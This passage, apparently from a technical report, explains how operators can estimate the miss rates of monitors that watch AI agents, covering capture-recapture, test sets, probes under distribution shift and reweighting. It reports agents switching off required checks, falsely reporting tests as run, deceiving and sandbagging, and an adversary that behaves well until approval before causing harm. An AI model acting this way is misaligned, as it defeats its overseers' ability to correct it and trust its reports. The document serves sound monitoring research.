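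Suppose the example service's monitor catches 95 failures and a second monitor catches 60, with 57 caught by both. The estimated total is 95 × 60 ÷ 57, or 100 failures. The first monitor therefore missed an estimated 5, of which the second caught 3 and neither caught 2. Reviewers have to confirm every flag from both monitors, but they don't have to read hundreds of thousands of unflagged sessions.

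The calculation treats the second monitor's 60 confirmed failures as a test of the first monitor, which missed 3 of them. That gives a miss rate of 5%, with a 95% upper bound of about 12.4%, so the sample is too small to show that the first monitor meets its limit. A doubtful assumption matters more than the sample size. The 60 failures are a fair test only if the second monitor is as likely to catch failures the first missed as failures the first caught.

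Failures that neither monitor can detect violate this assumption. If the service had 150 failures and neither monitor could detect 50 of them, the three counts would stay the same and the estimated total would still be 100. But the first monitor would have missed 55 of 150 failures, or 37%, rather than the estimated 5%.

The three counts don't determine what share of the first monitor's misses the second monitor catches, but an operator can vary this share to see how sensitive its result is. The first monitor's total misses equal 3 divided by the share. Under independence the share is 60%, which gives 5 misses. If the share is only 20%, the first monitor missed 15 failures, or 14% of the total.

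Software engineers have long faced a similar problem. To make critical systems more reliable, they had separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments cannot establish that such versions fail independently at very low failure rates. They also consider the theoretical arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it, and cite multi-version experiments as further support.

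Two monitors built from similar language models may have even more in common than two programs from separate teams. OpenAI gets some variety by running several monitors, including older models, on each of its agents' sessions. A probe and a text classifier may differ more, because they read different information. Human reports could also serve as the second source, but people tend to notice the same conspicuous failures that monitors catch. OpenAI's monitor reportedly flagged everything that employees had reported independently. The capture-recapture formula would then give an estimated miss rate of zero, even though both the monitor and the employees could easily have missed subtle failures.

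### Manufactured positives

When live failures are too scarce to estimate the miss rate, the operator can build a test set of failures. People can write transcripts of failures, agents can produce them in a simulated service, and the operator can replay past incidents. Because each case is a known failure, a few hundred can give a much tighter estimate than an audit. The estimate applies to live traffic only if live failures are about as easy for the monitor to detect as the test cases.

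Written examples of failures are often too obvious. The writer has the definition of a failure in mind and may make every step fit it, whereas a real unauthorised action can be one ambiguous command in a long session. Simulations produce more natural transcripts because a real agent chooses the actions. But the agent may meet fewer distractions than in live work, or recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

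Replayed incidents are the most realistic test cases. OpenAI, for instance, built new evaluations from failures it had seen during internal use of a long-running model. But an operator can replay only incidents that someone discovered. If the monitor flagged them the first time, it will usually flag them again, so its miss rate on them will be close to zero. The operator should therefore test on incidents found in another way, such as through a customer's complaint, though these are more likely to have caused visible harm.

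Testers can also design failures to escape the monitor. The miss rate on these cases is probably higher than on ordinary mistakes, so it is more useful for judging how well the monitor catches deliberate misuse than for estimating how many accidental failures go undetected each month.

The arithmetic shows how much depends on the resemblance. Suppose the monitor misses 6 of 300 manufactured positives. Its observed miss rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.9%, so it passes a 5% limit. Now suppose that these cases represent only 80% of live failures, and that the monitor misses half of the rest. Its true miss rate is

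0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 50% = 11.6%.

If the monitor missed every failure of a kind not represented in the test set, the overall miss rate would exceed 5% once such failures made up more than about 3% of live failures. An operator relying on manufactured positives therefore has to defend the claim that its test set represents nearly all live failures.

If the test set covers the right kinds of failure in the wrong proportions, the operator can weight each kind's miss rate by its share of live failures. But the operator usually knows those shares only from failures the monitor caught, which underrepresent the kinds it misses most.

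An operator can partly check whether manufactured failures are as hard to detect as live ones by comparing the monitor's scores on the two. The operator knows only about live failures that scored above the threshold, so the comparison should also exclude manufactured failures that scored below it. If manufactured failures mostly score 0.99 while live ones cluster just above the threshold, the manufactured cases are too easy. Similar scores are encouraging but can't show what the missed live failures look like.

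### Measuring how often the agents fail

Another approach is to estimate the total number of failures and subtract those the monitor caught. This is easiest when failures are common. In 2026, researchers used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from a public dataset and their own work. In 1.9% of the public sessions, the judge found severe evasion of monitoring or review, such as an agent switching off a required check to merge its own code. In 1.8%, it found that an agent had seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting tests it had never run.

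At a base rate of 1.9%, reviewers would need to label only about 3,100 random sessions to find 59 positives, compared with 590,000 in the example service. Labelling errors also matter less at the higher rate. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions would inflate a 1.9% rate by about a twentieth, but at a base rate of 0.01% it would flag about ten harmless sessions for every real failure.

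The judge was itself a learned monitor, so these base rates depend on its unknown miss rate. Its developers concentrated on removing false positives by having a second model argue against every severe verdict and telling the judge to call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence. They also found it hard to detect agents that misled users by omission. The true rates may therefore be higher. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, whose projects had strict review rules, so the rate could be quite different among other customers.

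For failures too rare to count, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the model fail more often and calculate back to its normal rate. Their method uses two versions of a model, usually one from before and one from after fine-tuning that suppressed the failure. At each token, it combines their probabilities:

log *p*_α = log *p*_before + α × (log *p*_before − log *p*_after) − normalising term.

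Setting α to −1 gives the model after fine-tuning, and setting it to 0 gives the model before. Larger values reverse the effect of fine-tuning and go beyond the original model, so the suppressed failure should become common. The method then has three steps:

1. **Amplify** the failure by increasing α.
2. **Locate** a suitable α without labels, by measuring how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The aim is to get many failures without coming so close to a 100% failure rate that the curve flattens.
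3. **Estimate** the failure rate there from one labelled batch, then use the token probabilities of the failed outputs to calculate how quickly the logarithm of that rate changes with α. Extending this slope as a straight line gives the rate at α = 0 or −1.

In the main example, a model has to compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. Measuring both versions' failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand outputs. The new method could estimate both rates from 1,024 labelled outputs at α = 4.5, of which 124 were failures. In the main tests, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements, including some for rates of only a few in 100,000.

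The method requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which must use the same tokenizer. It also assumes that reversing the fine-tuning makes the relevant failure more common, and that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a roughly straight line down to the normal rate. Reichherzer and colleagues tested only versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on short coding tasks with fixed prompts. The operator of an agent service would also have to average over many different tasks, and the straight-line relationship might not hold for long sessions.

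Even where the method works, its estimates are only accurate to within a factor of three, which is too imprecise for calculating a miss rate. If the estimate for the example service were 100 failures a month, the true number could be anywhere from about 33 to 300. The operator has confirmed 95 catches, so the true number must be at least 95, but the miss rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 68%. The method is better suited to roughly checking the assumed base rate, which the operator needs to set its limits.

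The amplified failures could also serve as manufactured positives for testing a monitor, but they may not resemble the normal model's failures. In 2 of the 12 estimates on longer functions, none of the failing programs found by direct sampling appeared among the amplified failures. In one of these cases, reweighting the amplified failures to match the normal model gave an estimate only about 1% as large as the directly measured rate. A test that uses those failures might therefore not include the kind that occurs in service.

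### What testing alone can show

Engineers of aircraft and railway software have faced even stricter limits. Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

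Even if a program improves quickly as developers fix bugs, reaching the target can take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the trend, they calculate that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend held that far.

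In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that bugs causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. In records from a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and only further testing can provide confidence that it has not.

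Developers who retrain a monitor on each miss they find can expect to eliminate the common misses soon, while the remaining ones become harder to find.

The example service's limits are much less strict than an aircraft's, but testing can still be impractical. A limit of one undetected data loss every two months is equivalent to one in 2 million sessions. To support that limit by random labelling alone, reviewers would have to read about 6 million sessions, or all the traffic from six months, without finding a miss.

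A Bayesian analysis can add other evidence, such as results on manufactured positives or experience with earlier versions of the monitor. Suppose this evidence makes the operator 90% confident that the monitor misses 5 failures a month, with a 10% chance that it misses 100. If an audit of 10,000 unflagged sessions then finds no failures, Bayes' rule raises the 90% to about 96%, so most of the operator's confidence still comes from the evidence available before the audit.

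Without such evidence, the analysis adds little to an ordinary test. If the operator initially considers every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible, then after 59 catches in a row, the probability that the monitor will catch all of the next 59 is only about 50%.

In a more cautious Bayesian approach, the operator justifies only one prior claim and then assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with it. If the operator can justify a 50% chance that the miss rate is at most 1%, a test with no misses in 59 positives makes it at least 92% likely that the rate is at most 5%. If the operator can justify only a 10% chance, that lower bound falls to 56%. A reviewer can therefore see how much the result depends on the prior and ask for the evidence behind it.

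Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence can support stronger claims than testing alone, but conclude that the gain is too small to demonstrate the extreme reliability some critical systems require. The example service's 5% limit is more attainable, but the operator's prior would rest largely on manufactured positives, so the operator would still have to justify its assumption about how closely they resemble the failures in its live traffic.

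## Testing under distribution shift before deployment

An operator can measure how much a monitor's performance drops under distribution shift by testing it on data that differ from the training data, preferably in ways the operator expects to see in service. The operator can't know, however, how closely these test cases resemble the failures that will occur after deployment.

### Planning the test

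The procedure has six steps:

1. List the shifts expected in use. For the example service, these might be longer sessions, a new language, a new tool and a new version of the agents' model.
2. Collect labelled failures and harmless sessions for each shift.
3. Keep some whole kinds of data out of both training and threshold choice.
4. Freeze the monitor and its threshold.
5. Run the monitor once on each slice and calculate both error rates, with upper bounds.
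6. Compare the worst slice with the limits, as well as the average over all slices.

The third step can change the result substantially. If the operator pools its data and splits them at random, every kind of test case also appears in training. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured the effect on probes that detect malicious prompts, using 29 public datasets. With random splits, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.998. When they held out one dataset at a time, the AUC of five probe designs fell to between 0.81 and 0.92. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 38.9% on the seven held-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, even though they chose a new threshold for each dataset.

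The number of kinds of data held out also limits what the test can show. A monitor that passes on ten unfamiliar kinds has only ten successes, no matter how many sessions each kind contains. Even if future kinds were drawn at random from the same source, the monitor could still fail on up to 26% of them, at 95% confidence.

The operator needs both the average miss rate and the miss rate on the worst slice because each slice's share of traffic can change. Suppose failures are spread evenly over five slices, and the monitor misses 2% in four of them and 17% in the fifth. Its average miss rate is 5%. If the fifth slice later produces half of all failures, the average rises to 9.5%, even though the miss rate within each slice is the same as in the test.

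### What testing many slices costs

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) points out that dividing a fixed budget among more slices leaves each with fewer observations and a smaller allowance for error. How much this matters depends on how the operator will use the results.

If the monitor must pass on every slice, the risk of accepting a bad one stays at 5% or less, as it does with separate tests for misses and false alarms. But good monitors fail much more often. For a monitor that truly misses 1% of failures on each of five slices, tested against a 5% limit, the chances are:

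| Positives per slice | Misses allowed | Chance of passing one slice | Chance of passing all five | Total positives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 5% | 295 |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 50% | 620 |
| 181 | 4 | 96% | 83% | 905 |
| 234 | 6 | 99% | 95% | 1,170 |

A single overall test with 181 positives would pass this monitor at least 95% of the time. Achieving the same pass rate across five slices takes 1,170 positives, about as many failures as the example service produces in a year. Collecting them would take longer if some slices produced fewer failures than others.

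An operator may instead accept the monitor only on the slices it passes. If passing a slice means catching all 59 of its positives, a monitor that misses 5% of failures on every slice has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. A Bonferroni correction can bring that chance below 5% by raising the minimum to 90 positives per slice, still with no misses.

Observed results also exaggerate the differences between slices. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of failures on each of ten slices, and each slice has 59 test positives. There is a 70% chance that at least one slice will show three or more misses, an apparent miss rate of over 5%. The operator should test the slice with the worst result again on new cases before retraining the monitor on it.

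Testing every combination of conditions would be too expensive. Three session lengths, five languages and four tools produce 60 slices, most with almost no failures. The operator has to choose a few slices where there is a plausible reason to expect the monitor to fail, such as long sessions for a probe trained on short ones.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues followed much of this procedure in their January 2026 study of monitors for cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and a few conversations, including 41 in which a harmless discussion turned into a request for an attack. They chose each threshold by minimising their weighted loss on a validation set of only short prompts.

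The test set included three kinds of data that neither training nor validation had covered: prompts of up to about a million tokens, attacks altered with known jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten by a language model. The familiar kinds of data also differed somewhat. For example, the ordinary prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation set but all about coding in the test set.

The table shows the results for six of the 16 methods:

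| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 35.50% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
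| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 38.52% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The first five methods missed about 9% to 14% of short attacks, but from none to nearly all of the long ones. The attention probe scores a prompt by a weighted average over its tokens, so a short harmful request can have little effect on the score of a million-token prompt. The MultiMax probe has several scoring components, called heads, and uses only the highest-scoring token for each. This prevents dilution, but a long harmless prompt has far more tokens that could score high by mistake. The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It did reasonably well on long prompts without being trained on any.

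Training on long prompts also worked, reducing the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. And because that probe had trained on long prompts, its result doesn't show how it would handle the next unexpected shift. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the rolling-window design, which the team developed to handle long prompts.

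No method was best on every slice. The probe that missed the fewest rewritten attacks (3.9%) flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest weighted loss but flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the rolling-window probe. All 16 methods missed more than 8% of attacks on the most familiar slice, short attacks, so none would have met a 5% miss limit even there.

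The validation set was also a poor guide for choosing among versions of the same probe. The version with the lowest validation loss often did much worse on the test set than the best of the 100 versions the team trained. A team can't use a validation set of only short prompts to identify the version that performs best on long ones.

Some of the slices were small. The team generated 2,147 long attacks but discarded 1,711 because they came from the same original requests as training prompts. The published percentages are consistent with 231 long attacks in the test, of which the attention probe missed 203, enough to show a serious failure. The MultiMax probe missed none, which puts an upper bound of about 1.3% on its miss rate if the cases are independent. For harmless multi-turn conversations, the percentages are consistent with only 61 cases. The best method's false-alarm rate of 1.64% there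 would be a single false alarm, with an upper bound of about 7.5% on the true rate.

### Lost ranking or a displaced threshold

A monitor can fail on a slice because its scores no longer separate failures from harmless cases. It can also fail when the scores still separate them but have all moved up or down, which leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

The attention probe may have missed most long attacks because its threshold was too high for long prompts. It also flagged no ordinary long prompts, as would happen if all long prompts scored lower than short ones. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads showed the opposite pattern, catching every long attack but flagging most ordinary long prompts. A different threshold for long prompts might have helped in both cases, but error rates at a single threshold aren't enough to determine how much.

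The operator can check whether the threshold is causing the misses by choosing a new one using the slice's own labelled cases. Suppose the example service's monitor misses 40% of failures in long sessions and flags 0.01% of harmless ones. The operator lowers the threshold for these sessions until the false-alarm rate reaches 0.1%. If the miss rate falls to 3%, the threshold was the problem. Because the operator knows each session's length in service, it can give long sessions their own threshold and then test that threshold on new cases.

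If the miss rate falls only to 30%, the monitor has lost much of its ability to rank long sessions correctly. It needs more varied training data, a different design or a second monitor alongside it. Recalibration and statistical corrections for shift cannot restore this ability, although the corrections can improve an estimate of the error rate.

The test has to compare the monitor's recall before and after the shift at a false-alarm rate the service can tolerate, because AUC can stay almost the same while that recall drops. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors to each prompt, such as a wrong letter or a missing full stop. Their linear probe's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. No threshold restored the original recall while keeping the false-alarm rate at 1%.

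### Deception probes in new scenarios

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that ranking worsened much more when the scenario changed. They trained a linear probe to distinguish honest from deceptive answers in role-play by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then tested it on three other scenarios. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.874 when the model concealed insider trading after being asked to confirm it, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a written report, and 0.606 when it deliberately performed below its ability (sandbagging).

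Probes trained directly on these scenarios reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations still contained the information. The original probe had relied on features specific to the role-play. To fix this, Yoo and Skapars split the training activations into 100 main directions of variation and had a language model describe each one and judge how well it would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 most promising directions reached 0.881 on the reports, without using any labels from them, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

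Probes can also transfer between quite different subjects. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to recognise true and false statements of five types, including definitions, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type generally worked well on the others. But they did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with the user, or when the prompt asked for false statements, so that telling the truth violated the user's expectation. A single probe trained on all these domains worked well on all of them.

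*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also found that more varied training helped. Probes on Google's Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary answers, but the largest model's probe fell to chance when the model answered in unusual styles, such as slang or formal academic prose. After training that included four of the styles, the probe's average AUROC on four others was 0.983.

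Kumar's data also suggest that a probe may be detecting something other than what its label implies. Kumar instructed the models to lie, but they answered correctly anyway in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, so those answers may have contained no real deception. In the two models checked, the probes separated these answers from honest ones just as well as they separated the real lies. The probes may have detected the instruction to deceive, which would make them unreliable for a model that deceives without being told to. Changing the writing style would not expose this problem, so an operator would need a test slice in which the suspected cue and the failure occur separately.

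### Typing errors and numerical settings

The damage from typing errors depended on where the probe read the model's activations. David and colleagues' linear probe read only the activation at the end of the user's message. An error changes the activation sharply at its own token, but most of the effect fades within about ten tokens, so errors near the end did the most harm. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 percentage points of recall, compared with 12 points for the linear probe.

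Spreading the errors through the message changed which designs did best. When the researchers put a typing error in every second word, a probe that averaged all tokens equally lost 16.8 points of recall. The linear probe lost 6.9, and the attention and MultiMax probes lost about 4. An operator that had tested only errors near the end could have chosen the design that lost the most recall when errors occurred throughout.

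The researchers, from the security company Zenity, also found two ways to improve the linear probe. Training it on messages with typing errors raised its recall on the original errors to 93.8%. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there with a retrained probe raised recall to 98.7%. They tested the probes on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ on other models.

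Changes in numerical settings appear much less harmful. Changing how many requests a server processes together, or the precision at which it stores numbers, slightly alters a model's activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and tested them under others, using three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For activations read at the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

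The results were less stable when the probes read text that the model was generating. Rounding differences sometimes changed a word, which then changed the text that followed. The probes' verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where two runs had produced different tokens, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the tokens matched. An operator can therefore test the monitor's numerical stability on recorded sessions, but running the agent again may produce a different session with a different correct label.

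Khatri's probes classified sentiment and spam, not safety failures. A change in 0.076% of verdicts might also matter more to the example service, whose false-alarm limit is 0.1%. The effect would depend on how many sessions score close to the service's much stricter threshold. The operator should compare verdicts case by case, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in overall accuracy.

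### Moving a probe to another model

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between two models with the same number of layers and activations of the same size, but the probes performed at chance level.

One method for making a probe portable runs several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, through every model. It then describes each new case by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. A probe trained on these angles can work with any model that has processed the same anchors, without new labels.

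Probes trained on one model often worked well on another. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the correct answers to multiple-choice questions had an AUROC of 0.948 on a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained directly on the larger model. Averaged within each type of task, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance.

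The transferred probes' performance varied by task. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they had an average AUROC of 0.944 for identifying correct answers to multiple-choice questions, but only 0.524 for predicting whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. Probes trained directly on GPT-OSS reached about 0.785 on the mathematics task, so the relevant information was available but the transferred probes didn't capture it. AUROCs for detecting unsafe answers from three new model families ranged from 0.575 to 0.876, although some estimates relied on very few unsafe answers.

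Transferred probes also lost more recall at a 10% false-alarm rate than would be expected from their AUROCs. With this method, the example service's operator might not need to label new training data when changing the agents' model, but would still need labelled failures from the new model for the acceptance test.

### Why an adversary is not a distribution

Each slice so far has been a fixed collection of cases, so its error rate has a clear meaning. An adaptive attacker's attempts don't form a fixed collection, because each one depends on what the attacker learned from earlier ones, and the attacker can drop methods that fail. Once a method works, the attacker can repeat or share it, and the monitor's miss rate on new attempts may jump from near zero to near 100%.

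A set of past attacks is still useful as a slice because it can show whether an old weakness has returned in a new version of the monitor. But the monitor's miss rate on that set applies only to those attacks. Kramár and colleagues considerably improved their results on long prompts, yet they say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

Constitutional Classifiers++, Anthropic's two-stage system, refused 0.05% of production traffic. This rate is related to the system's errors on real traffic, and it should remain informative while the traffic and the system stay similar. Cunningham and colleagues also report over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people tried to get past the safeguards. The hours indicate how much effort went into finding weaknesses, but they don't give a miss rate.

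If a 1,700-hour search finds no successful attack, the result doesn't give a valid statistical bound on how often future attackers will succeed. The hours searched are not a random sample of future attackers' efforts, and those attackers may have more skill, better information or more computing power. Even if every hour were an independent trial with the same chance of success, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one success per 570 hours. Ten people working full time for a month would put in about 1,600 hours, so that bound would allow them nearly three successes on average.

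An unsuccessful search shows only that testers with a certain level of skill and access failed to find a weakness in a certain amount of time. To make that result useful, the operator should record who the testers were, what they knew about the monitor, how many attempts they made and what reward they were offered for succeeding. The operator can also have similar testers attack a deliberately weakened version. If they defeat that version in 20 hours but fail against the full monitor in 1,700 hours, the longer search is more convincing than if they had failed against both.

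### A limit on testing before deployment

An adversary could also wait until testing is over. Singh's theorem, from October 2026, calculates how much harm this could cause under four assumptions:

- The adversary can see when the evaluator approves the system, before choosing its next action.
- The evaluator cannot withdraw the approval and does not inspect what happens afterwards.
- While inactive, the adversary leaves the full distribution of everything the evaluator observes exactly as it would be without an attack.
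- The adversary keeps its access after approval and can then cause a harmful event with probability *v* in each trial.

The proof is short. Before approval, the evaluator sees exactly what it would see in an unattacked system, so it approves the attacked system just as often and just as soon. The adversary then becomes active. If an unattacked system would receive approval after *S* trials, the expected number of harmful events by trial *n* is at least

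*v* × E[max(*n* − *S*, 0)],

where E means the average over possible approval times. This holds for any test, including one that adapts to earlier results or chooses cases at random.

A second result gives the extra harm over *H* uninspected trials after approval. If an unattacked system has a probability *p* of a harmful event in each trial and at least a 1 − *γ* chance of approval, the expected excess is at least

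*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (1 − *γ*).

For the example service, let a harmful event be an undetected failure. Suppose a monitor that normally misses 5 failures a month has a 95% chance of approval, and an adversary could raise the number of misses to 50. Over the next 1,000,000 sessions, the expected excess is at least

1,000,000 × (0.00005 − 0.000005) × 0.95 ≈ 43 undetected failures.

The formula doesn't include the number of test cases, so a larger test would reduce this excess only if it also made approval of an unattacked system less likely.

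The theorem describes what such an adversary could do, not how likely one is to exist. The third assumption is particularly demanding because the adversary must not leave even a statistical trace in anything the evaluator observes, so behaving well in most tests is not enough. An attacker who can't tell when testing has ended may also act too early or wait too long.

The operator can weaken the other assumptions by restricting access, continuing to inspect live sessions and keeping the power to withdraw approval. Singh shows that if the operator observes every outcome correctly and permanently stops the system at an alarm, a suitable statistical monitor can limit the number of failures above what a chosen reference rate would produce. This limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. But the example service can't observe its undetected failures, and Singh's formula is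 very loose for rare events. With a reference rate of 5 undetected failures per million sessions and a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would allow about 158,000 excess failures in a month.

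## Estimating performance on new traffic

After deployment, an operator may have labels for test results from the spring but none for sessions from the summer. Finding and labelling new failures is expensive, so the operator wants to know whether the old miss rate still applies. The answer depends on how much the new failures differ from the old ones and on what the operator can justify assuming about the difference.

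### The total variation bound

The simplest bound assumes nothing about how the monitor works. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The monitor misses this failure" is one such event, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + total variation distance between old and new positives.

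If the old miss rate is 5% and the distance is 0.1, the new miss rate can be as high as 15%. On the example service, that would mean 15 undetected failures a month instead of 5. The worst case occurs when a tenth of the old failures, all of which the monitor caught, are replaced by new ones that it always misses.

This bound leaves very little room for change. A monitor that caught all 124 of its test positives has an upper bound of 2.4% on its miss rate, so its miss rate on new traffic is guaranteed to stay within a 5% limit only if the distance is at most 0.026. The false-alarm limit is even more sensitive, because a distance of 0.001 between old and new harmless sessions could double a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

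The actual increase is often much smaller than the bound. In the earlier example with five slices, one slice grew from a fifth to half of all failures, which is a distance of 0.3 if nothing else changed. The bound allows the miss rate to rise from 5% to 35%, but it rose only to 9.5%.

The operator seldom knows this distance. Almost every transcript is unique, so two samples hardly overlap even when they come from the same source, and comparing them directly would give an estimate near 1. The operator can instead compare a simple feature, such as language, but this gives only a lower bound. If the distributions of languages in old and new failures are 0.3 apart, the full distance is at least 0.3. If the distributions match, the failures may still differ in other ways. Both comparisons also require a sample of new failures, and with enough of those the operator could measure the new miss rate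 directly.

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) derive a similar bound for thresholds set from weighted past cases. The bound is the error limit plus twice the weighted average distance between the score distributions of the past cases and that of the new one. Because these distances are unknown, Opoku and Banahene substitute the measurable distance between the prompts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content), multiplied by a constant. The constant is also unknown, so they present the result as a description of how the added term grows with drift, not as a computable certificate.

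### Reweighting old test results

The operator can do better under covariate shift, when only the inputs change. It can then weight each old test case by the density ratio,

*w*(*x*) = frequency of input *x* in new traffic ÷ frequency of *x* in old traffic,

and calculate the new miss rate as the total weight of the missed positives divided by the total weight of all positives.

Suppose that a test used 300 failures drawn at random from those in the old traffic, and that long sessions have since grown from 10% to 50% of all sessions:

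| Session length | Test positives | Missed | Share of old traffic | Share of new traffic | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 270 | 3 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Long | 30 | 6 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The monitor missed 9 of 300 in the test, or 3%. The weighted miss rate is

(3 × 0.56 + 6 × 5) ÷ (270 × 0.56 + 30 × 5) ≈ 10.6%,

more than twice the limit. The operator needed no new labels for this, because session length is visible in unlabelled traffic. If a session of a given kind is as likely to be a failure as before, the weights for all sessions also apply to the failures.

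Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

(sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights.

In this example, reweighting reduces the effective sample size by almost two thirds, to 108. The estimate depends mostly on the 30 long sessions, and the true miss rate among those could be as high as 36%.

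Reweighting works only if every kind of new session also occurred in the old data. If the old test included no Turkish sessions, reweighting cannot account for them. Reweighting also assumes that long sessions are otherwise the same as before. If they are now long because customers use a new tool, the six old misses may be a poor guide to the new miss rate.

Errors in the weights matter too. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) test a procedure that tries to certify that a question-answering system can answer a required share of new questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. Given the exact weights, the procedure certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings. When it had to estimate the weights for predefined groups of questions, it certified only 8. It broke no limits in either case. The researchers also prove that if only an upper limit on the size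 of the weights is known, no certificate can work across all shifts within that limit, however much data one collects.

### Weighted conformal prediction and collapsed weights

The same weights can be used to choose a new threshold. Where the ordinary conformal rule counts cases, weighted conformal prediction adds up their weights. It allows a threshold if

(weight of missed positives + weight of new case) ÷ (weight of all positives + weight of new case) ≤ limit.

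With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule, which allows 14 misses among 300 positives at a 5% limit. With the weights in the table, a new long session has a weight of 5, so the missed positives can weigh at most 10.25 in total. The threshold could miss 18 positives if all were short, but only two if all were long.

Session length has only two values here, so its weights are easy to calculate. For whole texts, a common approach is to train a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones and use its odds as the density ratio. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this on four classifiers of harmful text, with 300 labelled calibration cases for each. For each text, the method produces the set of verdicts it cannot rule out, and this set was meant to include the correct verdict 90% of the time.

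For three of the four classifiers, every calibration case received the same weight, so the method did not adapt to the new traffic. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, which let the regression separate the few hundred old and new cases perfectly. It therefore gave every old case almost no chance of being new, and every calibration case received a weight of 0.1, the minimum Leong had set.

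The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not detect this failure. When 300 cases all have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is 30² ÷ 3 = 300, the highest possible value. An operator who checked only that number would conclude that reweighting had not reduced precision. Counting the weights at the permitted minimum or maximum is a better check.

Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights helped in part. On a collection of public jailbreak prompts, it raised the share of sets that included the correct verdict from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong did not measure the improvement on other kinds of shift. The weights also can't correct for a change that appears only in the information that compression discards.

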